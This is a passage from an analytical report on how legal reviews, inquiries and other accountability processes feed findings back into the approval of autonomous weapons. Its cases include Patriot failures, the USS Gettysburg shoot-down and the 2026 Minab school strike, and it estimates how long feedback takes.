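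The lawyers first ask whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific military target. They then ask whether troops could use it lawfully in the expected conditions. When they review a rifle, they can largely leave it to the soldier to tell fighters from civilians. The drone's software takes over part of that task, so the lawyers have to judge how well the software does it.

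Reviewers of cyber weapons have faced a similar problem. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner suggests that how they apply targeting law and the ban on indiscriminate weapons can guide reviews of AI systems, and he recommends drawing on their assessment frameworks and toolkits. The comparison is useful because both cyber weapons and AI systems run on software that can change after approval, whereas an artillery shell stays much the same.

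The committee may recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. It could keep the drone away from villages, limit its targets to vehicles, or require new tests before the army takes it to another region. These conditions have little effect unless somebody writes them into the operators' instructions and the rules of engagement. The committee could also make approval depend on a correction, such as applying the 99% recognition threshold to each person, so that an inquiry's finding becomes a requirement for the next version.

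### Dutch advice and American approval

The Netherlands has had a weapons review committee, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons, since 1978. It advises the minister, who remains responsible for the decision. The committee is separate from the CAVV, whose definition of autonomous weapons Verdiesen adopted.

The United States supplements its legal review with a second procedure for autonomous weapons. The defence department introduced it in 2012 with Directive 3000.09 and rewrote the directive in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research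 and engineering.

| | Dutch advisory committee | US senior review (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 36 | Defence department policy |
| Main question | Could troops use the weapon lawfully? | Is it lawful, reliable and well tested, and does it leave room for human judgement? |
| Result | Advice | Approval or refusal by senior officials |
| Timing | Study, development, acquisition or adoption | Before formal development and again before fielding |
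| Exceptions | None in Article 36 | Exempt types of weapon, and waivers for urgent military need |

The American exemptions cover some of the weapons with the longest history of automatic fire. One applies to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption is practical because incoming missiles leave little time for a human decision. But Patriot has gone badly wrong even under supervision, so the exemption removes a check on the weapons with the most past findings to learn from.

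The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Systems that are exempt or receive a waiver still need a legal review. The department can change all of these rules without new legislation because they are policy. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to inform Congress within 30 days of making a change.

The senior American officials who review weapons can respond to a wider range of findings than a lawyer applying Article 36. If an inquiry found that operators had too little time to understand a drone's recommendation, the officials could refuse approval on that ground alone, whereas the lawyer would first have to show that the short decision time made lawful use impossible in some circumstances. But the officials also run the department's policy, research and purchasing. That gives them the power to act on a finding,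 but they are hardly independent when judging whether it discredits a weapon they want.

### Can one committee use every kind of finding?

As part of the Five-Point feedback system, Verdiesen proposes an international standard that would require review committees to monitor and act on the findings of all four kinds of forum. Findings from real and imaginary cases show how well this would work.

The hypothetical drone that fired based on a group's average score is an easy case, because the fault affects whether the drone can distinguish fighters from civilians, which is a legal question. A committee with the scores and the formula could refuse to approve the weapon until somebody corrected the fault.

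The British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 is a harder case. Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles were a serious design fault, but the laws of war do not generally protect soldiers from their own side. A review committee concerned only with legality could therefore find a weapon lawful even if it sometimes shoots down friendly aircraft. The committee might still object that criteria broad enough to include a Tornado could also include a civilian airliner, but someone would have to make that argument, because the original finding concerned an allied crew.

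Criminal judgments are also poorly suited to weapons review, because a court can convict a commander without examining how the drone chose its targets. The technical evidence from the trial would often help more than the verdict, so the committee would need permission to see it, including evidence heard in closed session.

Parliament may object to a weapon that is lawful. Suppose members of parliament pass a motion that no Dutch drone should select people as targets, because they believe this offends human dignity. The committee cannot declare such drones illegal because of a motion. If its lawyers report that the weapon passed the review, the minister could wrongly present their report as an answer to parliament's ethical objection. The minister should instead put the motion directly into the purchase requirements, or refuse and tell parliament why.

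Much of what investigators learned from Hawija would also lie outside a weapons review, because it concerned intelligence rather than the aircraft or bombs. A committee could use such findings only if it examined how troops would use the weapon with intelligence from an ally. That examination would be reasonable for an autonomous weapon, because the target data may determine what the software attacks, but the committee's remit would have to include it explicitly.

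Confidentiality is also a problem, because an auditor who sends a finding to a secret committee may never learn whether its members read it. If the committee only advises, the minister can reject a good recommendation and nobody outside the ministry will notice. The ministry could solve much of this without publishing secrets by telling the auditor in writing what it did about the finding.

The members may also be reluctant to admit that they should have found a fault before they approved the weapon. If Gaeta is right that weapons reviewers could face criminal charges for serious failures, an admission might become evidence against them. Someone who took no part in the original approval should therefore decide whether a finding warrants a new review.

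The committee would work best if it received the findings that bear on legality, and other findings went to officials who can change the requirements for other reasons. Sending everything to the lawyers would make it clear where findings should go, but it would also encourage the ministry to assume that any weapon the lawyers approved had no faults.

### When a fielded weapon needs another review

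Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. A missile that a state buys for the first time is new to that state, even if other armies have used it for years. A substantially modified weapon can also need a new review. Deciding which software changes are substantial is difficult because engineers may correct a spelling mistake on a screen and retrain the recognition software in the same update.

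Diplomats have tried to define which modifications should trigger a review in a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The table applies this wording to some possible changes.

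| Event | Would the December 2025 wording call for a new review? |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recognition software | Yes, if the impact on targeting is significant |
| Engineers apply the threshold to each person instead of the group's average | Probably, because this changes which people the drone attacks |
| Engineers replace the navigation software | Only if this significantly changes the anticipated effects |
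| The army moves an unchanged drone from empty desert to farmland | Not clearly, because nobody has modified the drone |
| An inquiry finds an old fault in an unchanged drone | Not clearly, for the same reason |
| The drone alters its own recognition software | Uncertain, because the draft does not mention self-modification here |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most for learning from accidents. A rule triggered only by software changes would not have applied to the Army's use of Patriot in crowded airspace in 2003. Nor would an inquiry's finding trigger it until someone decided to act on the finding, which may never happen. The draft applies its measures "as applicable" throughout a weapon's life, which a conscientious state could read as covering both cases, but a less conscientious state could read as excluding them.

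The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the word "significant" because it thought the word could be interpreted too permissively. Deleting it would close one loophole but could leave a committee with too many trivial updates to review. Under the 2023 US directive, a modified weapon needs another senior review if it differs substantially from the approved one, for instance in its algorithms, missions, environment or targets. That list gives more guidance than the word "significant" alone, though officials still have to decide what "substantially" means.

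The average error rate is a poor guide to whether a software update is significant enough to need a review. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 images, 100 show shepherds. The old software makes 200 mistakes, one of them about a shepherd. The new software makes only 100, but ten are about shepherds. The overall error rate has halved from 2% to 1%, while the rate for shepherds has risen from 1% to 10%. Engineers who reported only the average could honestly call the update an improvement and see no reason for a review.

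The people who write an update should therefore not decide alone whether it is significant. They could send the committee a short description of every update and the test results for each relevant group of people. The committee could pass most updates quickly and select the few that need a full examination. A new type of target, a new kind of terrain or a relevant finding from a forum should trigger a review automatically, whether or not the software has changed.

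### Certifying a weapon that learns

If a weapon changes its own software in the field, the committee has no fixed version to approve. Even a system that doesn't change needs a lot of testing. Suppose the committee wants to be 95% confident that a drone wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 3,000 trials. If the drone then alters its recognition software overnight, the committee has test results only for the old version.

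The safest solution is to separate learning from use. Drones can collect images in the field, and engineers can retrain a copy of the software, test it and submit it for review. The armed forces then install a locked version on every drone. They adapt more slowly to an enemy's new camouflage, but an investigator can establish which version made a mistake.

The UN group's December 2025 draft sets a looser limit, under which states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would stop a drone from extending its own search area. It might not stop the drone from gradually changing what it classifies as a rifle, because the order to attack armed fighters in that area would remain the same.

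A committee could also approve fixed limits around software that keeps learning, such as a separate program that blocks any attack outside a certain area or after a certain number of shots. Engineers can test such limits fairly easily, and learning would not affect them as long as the drone could not rewrite the program. But the limits would only contain the damage, because the drone could still learn to mistake a staff for a rifle inside the permitted area.

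### The UN text of 2026

The expert group spent 2024 to 2026 preparing elements that a future international agreement might contain. An international standard of the kind Verdiesen proposes could have started there. She had attended the forum as a member of the Dutch delegation.

The December draft recommended that states conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations and take measures against automation bias. It relied on voluntary contributions for exchanging experience about reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Stop Killer Robots objected that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36, so a recommendation understated what most states had agreed to do.

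The draft was firmer on accountability. People and states remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, a principle the group had already adopted in 2018. States "must" also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war, and to take appropriate action.

The GGE on LAWS draft did not connect its duty to investigate incidents with its provisions on weapons review, although the two belong together. A state could investigate an incident thoroughly and discipline the operator without ever telling the people who review the weapon. The investigations are internal, so the draft did not involve an outside forum either. The duty to investigate also did not cover accidents that broke no law. The draft therefore lacked the same link that Verdiesen found missing, though one more sentence could have added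 it.

Reviewers also need evidence from the weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at a consultation before the group's March session complained that the text no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

Diplomats changed the text up to the last evening. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged them to preserve the existing elements as a baseline. On 3 September the chair presented a revised version, and an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records his reasons. He reworded several paragraphs to allow for states' different legal obligations. He also used "material" throughout as the threshold for a relevant change, because he found words like "substantially" too vague. Without examples, engineers will probably find "material" no easier to apply.

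The chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues that would have spelled out what a state had to do after a negative review. In the December version, states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the compromise.

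According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's discussion, the chair explained that the text defines these weapons by what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that could choose and attack targets alone would count even if its crew normally steered it by hand. Review committees could sensibly adopt the same test. Otherwise a manufacturer might present a drone as remotely controlled and treat its autonomous mode as a minor feature.

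The wording on reviews seems to have become stronger by then. In the same session, the Turkish delegate listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing the word "must", but said that such paragraphs bind each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. The delegate added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. A country that buys a foreign weapon could therefore have to review software that it is not allowed to examine.

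The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", and an article from the Lieber Institute concludes that it does little more than repeat existing law. That criticism is largely fair for weapons reviews, since states that already had to conduct them gained little, and Türkiye said it had accepted no new duty. The most useful idea in the drafts was an explicit trigger for reviewing modified weapons, because Article 36 leaves to interpretation when a modified weapon needs review.

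### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. The CCW holds these conferences every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries also proposed formal negotiations.

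About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party could block a decision. The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. "Develop" was a compromise because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

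The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiations, and pointed out that 163 states had called for them in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

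An international duty to send findings to weapons reviewers is therefore unlikely before 2028, and even then it may be voluntary. States can agree on common practice sooner. According to UNODA, the UN research institute UNIDIR presented a field manual during the March session with realistic scenarios and questions for legal analysis. Review committees in different countries could work through the same scenarios and compare their answers without sharing source code. If they added scenarios based on real accidents, each committee could check whether its own country's weapon had a fault that investigators had found in another country's.

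A government can go further without an international agreement. The Dutch minister could instruct the advisory committee to consider relevant findings from all four kinds of forum, and require the ministry to respond to any recommendation it rejects. The American department could add the same requirement to its directive. Neither step would oblige a manufacturer to provide the necessary data, so the purchase contract would still have to guarantee access to it for as long as the weapon remained in service.

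## How each kind of accountability limits the timing of feedback

A weapons review committee can't act on a finding before receiving it, even if it has a duty to consider every finding. Engineers may report a fault within days, while an independent commission may take years. If the armed forces replace the weapon's software every month, the commission may describe a version no longer in use, or the fault may have remained through every update because nobody told the engineers to look for it.

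### Verdiesen's argument about frequency

Anyone who designs a feedback system has to decide how often the feedback should come. Verdiesen answers this separately for each type of accountability, by asking what sets it in motion:

- Political accountability usually forms part of the review after a mission, or follows an incident that requires a hearing.
- Legal accountability follows a violation of the law.
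- Administrative accountability starts when an institution or another actor requests it.
- Professional accountability follows a breach of internal rules or a code of conduct. For an autonomous weapon, this could be a deviation from the preset criteria that somebody notices in the after-action review.

Nobody can predict most of these triggers, so Verdiesen concludes that nobody can set a time frame for the whole process in advance. She makes an exception for weapons review, because states could decide how often a committee examines a weapon if they standardised the review. She argues that states should review autonomous weapons more often than they now review new weapons, because the software makes decisions by itself. She leaves the interval to whoever designs the standard.

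The argument is convincing for criminal trials, because prosecutors can bring charges only after a suspected crime, not on a fixed schedule. But the other types are more flexible than the list suggests. Auditors can work both on request and on a regular schedule. The Pentagon's testing office reports every year on weapons programmes, and the Dutch defence ministry has agreed to tell parliament at least once a year about claims of civilian casualties that it did not investigate further.

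The argument also gives little indication of how long a process takes once it has begun. The general who investigated the Kunduz hospital strike reported within six weeks, while the Sorgdrager commission reported on Hawija after almost ten years, although each inquiry followed a single air strike. A government can set deadlines for what happens after an incident, even if it cannot control when the incident occurs. The Dutch government did this when it required after-action reports within 72 hours.

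Scheduled reviews can be slow. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year, an annual review will leave it unexamined for six months on average and for up to twelve. Scheduled reviews are most useful for faults that no incident has exposed, since nothing else would prompt anyone to look for them.

### The parts of the feedback delay

The feedback delay *D* is the time from an event to the resulting change in the weapon, its requirements or its rules of use. For a change in the weapon, it has five parts:

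*D* = detection + inquiry + decision + modification + renewed review.

Somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause and decide to correct it. Engineers then change the weapon, and reviewers check the new version. A government that speeds up only one of these steps may save very little time.

An early failure of the Patriot air defence system is the best-documented example, because auditors at GAO, which works for the US Congress, dated nearly every step. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

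The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into a decimal, and its 24-bit registers could not hold the result precisely enough. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system had been on. Alpha Battery, at the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its error was about a third of a second and its radar was searching for the Scud almost 700 metres from the right place.

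The Army already knew about the fault. Its Patriot Project Office in Alabama had received Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), citing Army documents, reports that the tape containing the software had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February. Both dates can be right, because the tape still had to travel to the battery.

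The engineers therefore needed at most five days to confirm and correct the fault, while delivery took ten. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in a war took time. "Modification" has to include delivery and installation, or the formula will leave out the longest step in this case.

Patriot had no built-in data recorder, so detection depended on commanders connecting external ones. American commanders did not, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did, and without their recordings the Project Office would have had no reason to start work on 11 February.

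A change in the rules of use could have taken effect sooner than the new software. Switching Patriot off and on reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. The Israeli data showed that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20% after eight hours. According to the Project Office, Patriot loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. On 21 February, four days before the attack, they warned units about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. The same message could have included an order to restart every eight hours.

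In other cases, people detect a problem but delay acting on it. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea because its crew believed the aircraft was an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected safely. People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack, but they relied on electronic identification. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the identification system had repeatedly malfunctioned in the weeks before, and that the strike group had done essentially nothing about it.

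The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025. Investigators put much of the blame on the ship's commanding officer, whose decision to fire they considered "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) also reports that the Navy spent $55 million after the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system. The article states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shoot-down, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a malfunctioning identification system that night. It doesn't give a date for the corrections, so the full feedback delay is unknown.

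### How long real cases took

The table compares these two cases with others whose dates are reasonably clear. It classifies an armed force's investigation of its own personnel as professional accountability, following Verdiesen.

| Case | Kind of accountability | Period measured | Duration | Ended in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock fault, 1991 | None: users reported to an engineering office | Israeli data to new software in Dhahran | 15 days | Changed weapon |
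| Scud attack on Dhahran, 1991 | Administrative | Attack to auditors' report | 344 days | Report |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Administrative | Shoot-down to published British findings | About 14 months | Report |
| Patriot after the 2003 shoot-downs | Several inquiries | First shoot-down to better classification software | Up to 21 months | Changed weapon |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Professional | Attack to investigating general's report | 39 days | Report |
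| Hawija, 2015 | Legal | Strike to prosecutor's final decision | Under 3 years | No prosecution |
| Hawija, 2015 | Political | Strike to Sorgdrager commission's report | Over 9½ years | Report |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Professional | Shoot-down to published findings | 347 days | Report, with undated corrections |

Only two of the cases in the table ended with a change to the weapon. In the faster case, the engineers learned of the fault from users and corrected it without any forum asking them to. In the other, it is unclear which inquiry prompted the new software, or whether the Army would have written it anyway.

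The table probably makes accountability look slower than it usually is, because serious and disputed incidents leave the best records, while few people write about a fault that a squadron reports and a contractor repairs within a week. The rows also measure different things, since a report completes only the inquiry and later steps must follow.

A congressional subcommittee chairman requested the auditors' report on Dhahran, which fits Verdiesen's account of how administrative review begins. The report appeared almost a year after the Army had corrected the software, but it was still useful. The auditors repeated the key calculations to check that the correction worked, and they documented the missing recorders and the vague warning, which new software could not fix.

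### How often military software changes

There are few published figures on how often armed forces update the software in autonomous weapons. The closest are for related systems, and some are targets or companies' claims.

The US Navy has updated some underwater drones slowly. Crews who trained with one model, the Lionfish, found that its software needed critical updates. According to the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, they took the software out of the drone and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024).

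Domino Data Lab, a software company in San Francisco, says it has cut the time it takes to teach mine-hunting drones to recognise a new type of mine from as much as six months to days, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026). The claim needs independent confirmation, because the company had just won a contract worth up to $99.7 million and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The software also lets the Navy monitor how well the recognition models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. If it works as described, it shortens the feedback delay as well as the update interval.

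The most ambitious official target is in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). The secretary ordered officials to arrange with AI suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The target applies to general models that companies sell to the department, not specifically to weapons software. But one project in the memo would use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack, so a new general model could influence who gets attacked even if a missile's own software stays the same.

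In Ukraine, the war determines how quickly drones change. The analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and counter-drone defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes Ukrainian development cycles that have shrunk from years to weeks or even days. These cycles are for whole designs and tactics, so they don't show how often a particular drone gets new software, but they do affect how long a finding stays relevant. When Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog in late 2025, the Ukrainians replaced ordinary cameras with thermal ones on many of their drones. If an inquiry had just explained why recognition software made mistakes with daylight images, its explanation might not have applied to thermal images.

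### How many versions appear before the correction

If a new version enters service every *U* days, on average *D*/*U* versions appear during a feedback delay of *D* days. The two calculations below are illustrations, and the second combines figures from unrelated systems.

The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the 1990–91 conflict. If these changes were spread evenly over the seven months from August 1990 to February 1991, the interval was about 35 days and *D*/*U* was 15/35, or about 0.4, so the correction would usually have arrived before the next scheduled version. If all six changes fell within the six weeks of fighting, the interval was about a week and the ratio was about two.

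Suppose a drone today has software that changes every 30 days, the period that the Department of War set for general models, and an inquiry's findings become public after 347 days, as they did for the *Gettysburg*. Then *D*/*U* = 347/30, or about 12. This is a minimum, because the 347 days don't include any time after the findings were public. If the inquiry took as long as the Sorgdrager commission's, *D*/*U* would be almost 118.

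A high ratio means the finding is probably out of date. Suppose each new version has a one in ten chance of removing the fault by accident, for instance because the engineers retrained the software on better images. The chance that the fault remains after 12 versions is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The investigators would then be explaining a mistake that the current drone probably no longer makes, though it may well make new ones.

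The ratio *D*/*U* does not measure harm. If engineers never updated the drone, the ratio would be zero, but every attack during the delay would carry the same risk. A drone type that attacks 20 times a day would make 6,940 attacks in 347 days. If the fault caused one wrongful attack in 1,000, about seven would follow the original one before the findings came out. Slowing updates would therefore improve the ratio without protecting anybody. Preventing those seven attacks requires shortening the delay or restricting the drone until the findings come out.

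Faster updates can also shorten the delay. If the Army could have sent the Patriot correction electronically in 1991, it would have saved most of the ten days spent transporting it. But faster delivery doesn't reduce the time investigators spend waiting for records or ministers spend deciding whether to act, so these make up a larger share of the remaining delay.

### Which findings can wait

The differences in speed suggest a division of labour. Courts, parliaments and commissions could focus on values and general rules, which change slowly, and leave technical requirements to engineers and military supervisors, who can respond in days. Nobody appears to have tested this idea, but it fits some of the cases. The Sorgdrager commission's criticism that ministers had misinformed parliament was as relevant in 2025 as it would have been in 2016. The question raised by Verdiesen's imaginary drone,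 whether a recognition threshold should apply to each person or to a group's average, would also still matter after a dozen software versions.

Some rules have to change within days. An order to restart Patriot every eight hours would have been a rule of use, and a commission that recommended it a year later would have been too late to save anyone at Dhahran. Policy can also change before an inquiry finishes. The January 2026 memo gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. An inquiry that began on the day of the memo and lasted as long as the *Gettysburg* investigation would have reported on conduct under terms that no longer applied.

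Technical faults can last for many years. The identification problems that the Defense Science Board criticised in 2005 were already old, and malfunctions in an identification system were again a problem on the *Gettysburg* almost 20 years later. Even a slow forum would have had time to deal with faults like these, and its main difficulty would have been getting somebody to fund the repairs.

A forum's speed should therefore depend on how long the fault is likely to last and how much damage it can do in the meantime. A court can take three years to interpret a rule that has been in force for decades, but a recognition error that could kill somebody next week needs a faster response.

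Engineers can also keep a technical finding useful for later versions by turning it into a permanent test. After the Scud attack, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems in Patriot. If it repeated such a test for every later version, nobody would have to rediscover the clock fault. For a drone that mistook a shepherd's staff for a rifle, the test could be a set of images of shepherds that every update must classify correctly before release. An inquiry that supplied those images after a year would still improve the thirteenth version and every later one. Engineers would need to add images whenever the drone got a new camera or moved to a new region.

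### Acting before an inquiry ends

Before investigators finish, a defence ministry can stop using a suspect weapon, let its approval expire, review it at fixed intervals, or have a review start automatically when errors become too frequent. All of these options put the military at some disadvantage, and soldiers may die as a result. Procedures that delay updates can also be dangerous, since the 28 soldiers at Dhahran died because a correction came too late.

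**Suspension** is the quickest option because it needs only an order. It is also the most harmful if the weapon protects people. The restriction that effectively took Patriot out of combat after the 2003 shoot-downs was still in place 14 years later. A suspension should therefore have an end date or conditions for lifting it.

Commanders can limit the disruption by suspending only the dangerous use. They could stop flying a drone over farmland but keep flying it over the sea, or require a person to approve each attack if the drone has a radio link. Some interruptions can also be very short. A 90-second restart of Patriot every eight hours would have taken a battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time, whereas each software update required a shutdown of at least one or two hours. Commanders could have staggered the restarts so that several batteries were never off at once.

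The person who decides whether to suspend a weapon should not be the one who most needs it that day. A commander under attack will nearly always find a reason to keep using it, and may be right. It might be better for the safety authority to suspend the weapon by default after a credible report of a wrongful attack, and to let a senior officer override the suspension in writing. The override would keep troops protected and leave a record for a later forum to question.

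Expiring approvals would make delay a problem for the ministry, giving it a reason to help investigators finish. Under a permanent approval, a ministry that postpones a decision keeps its weapon. If the approval lasted 90 days, an inquiry as long as the one into the *Gettysburg* would span three or four renewals, and each time an official would have to sign knowing that the cause was still unexplained.

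An approval could run out in the middle of a battle, and the enemy might even plan around the expiry date if it became known. The ministry would need a way to extend approvals in an emergency, but renewal would become a formality if officials used the extension every time. In the United States, the rule would also need a basis in legislation. The Department of War memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. The board might soon waive an expiry date that existed only in department policy.

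**Periodic review** disrupts a battle less but requires a great deal of staff time and testing. Few test centres could repeat thousands of trials every month to confirm that a drone's error rate was still low. Reviewers may also fall behind. If a full review takes 30 days and a new version appears every seven, about four versions will be under review at any moment, and troops will either wait for an urgent correction or use software that nobody has approved. A ministry could reserve full reviews for a few versions a year and give the others a short set of automatic tests, but it would miss some faults between full reviews.

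The US memo rejects this kind of caution in general terms. It tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means roughly that an AI system does not behave as its users intend. Dhahran shows the harm that slowness can do, but the correction there addressed a known fault, and the engineers had Israeli data to work from. When a working model is replaced within 30 days because a newer one exists, it's less clear what soldiers would lose by waiting another month. The memo orders officials to measure how fast AI systems are deployed, how much people use them, and how they affect missions. The measures it names do not include the number of times a system contributed to an attack on the wrong target.

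**Automatic review** would use that number. Manheim and Homewood describe something similar, anomaly detection, in which software alerts people to unusual behaviour so that they can intervene. Alerts can prevent harm only if somebody has the power to act on them.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose a ministry approved a drone assuming it makes one wrongful attack in 1,000, and orders a review after four or more in any batch of 1,000 attacks. A drone that still performs as approved would trigger a needless review in about 2% of batches. If the true rate rose to five in 1,000, about 74% of batches would trigger a review. Lowering the threshold to two wrongful attacks would raise this to 96%, but about 26% of batches from a drone performing as approved would then trigger one too. If every review grounded the drone, troops would often lose the use of it unnecessarily.

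These figures assume that investigators find every mistake. If they found only half, the four-mistake rule's chance of detecting the fivefold increase would fall from 74% to 24%. Units would also have a reason to report fewer mistakes, because each report would bring them closer to losing the drone. An enemy who learned the threshold might try to provoke mistakes, for example by disguising civilian vehicles as military ones.

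Frequent software updates make the statistics less reliable. A drone type that attacks ten times a day would take 100 days to complete a batch of 1,000 attacks. Monthly updates would replace its software three times in that period, so the batch would mix results from several versions, and a dangerous version could go unnoticed among better ones. For rare but serious mistakes, the ministry would do better to review the weapon after a single case. It would also do better to count less serious errors, such as false alarms that an operator cancelled in time, because these happen often enough to show a trend within a month.

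## How the four kinds trigger, help and obstruct one another

Even a fast inquiry can come too late if nobody starts it in time. Prosecutors, auditors and parliaments usually learn of an attack from others, such as the unit that carried it out or a newspaper. A criminal inquiry can also obstruct a technical one, because people who fear prosecution may tell engineers less about what went wrong.

### How one process starts another

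The most dependable trigger is a standing duty to pass reports on. Dutch after-action reports go to the prosecutor even if nobody complains, so a military report can start a criminal investigation. But the prosecutor initially knows only what the commander wrote, and the report on Hawija mentioned no suspected civilian casualties.

Audits are weaker triggers, since a parliament or ministry can ignore them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that in 2020 congressional auditors flagged long-standing deficiencies in the main US target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

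On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database.

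The Minab school strike was not an autonomous attack. The US military used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to process intelligence and rank targets, but the US commander said that people made the final decisions. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not show that software decided to attack the school. The case is still useful because it set off several kinds of accountability within months.

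### What reporters and campaigners can start

Much of the early evidence about Minab came from outside government. Reuters found that the school had its own website. Amnesty International used satellite images to establish that a wall separating the school from the naval compound had appeared between 2013 and 2016. CNN reported, citing people briefed on preliminary findings, that the military had used outdated intelligence to set the coordinates.

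In early March, 46 Democratic senators and then more than 120 Democratic members of the House wrote to the Pentagon. The House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. By 24 March they were still waiting for an official explanation.

The Pentagon's internal inquiry found that faulty intelligence, old images and heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the inquiry, and the Pentagon has not released the full investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two February strikes, including this one. Its report is not binding but could help a later case in an international court.

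Reporters may not have caused the Pentagon's inquiry, since some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Reporters' influence is clearer in the Hawija case, where Dutch journalists identified the strike before the minister did, and the House then called for an independent inquiry.

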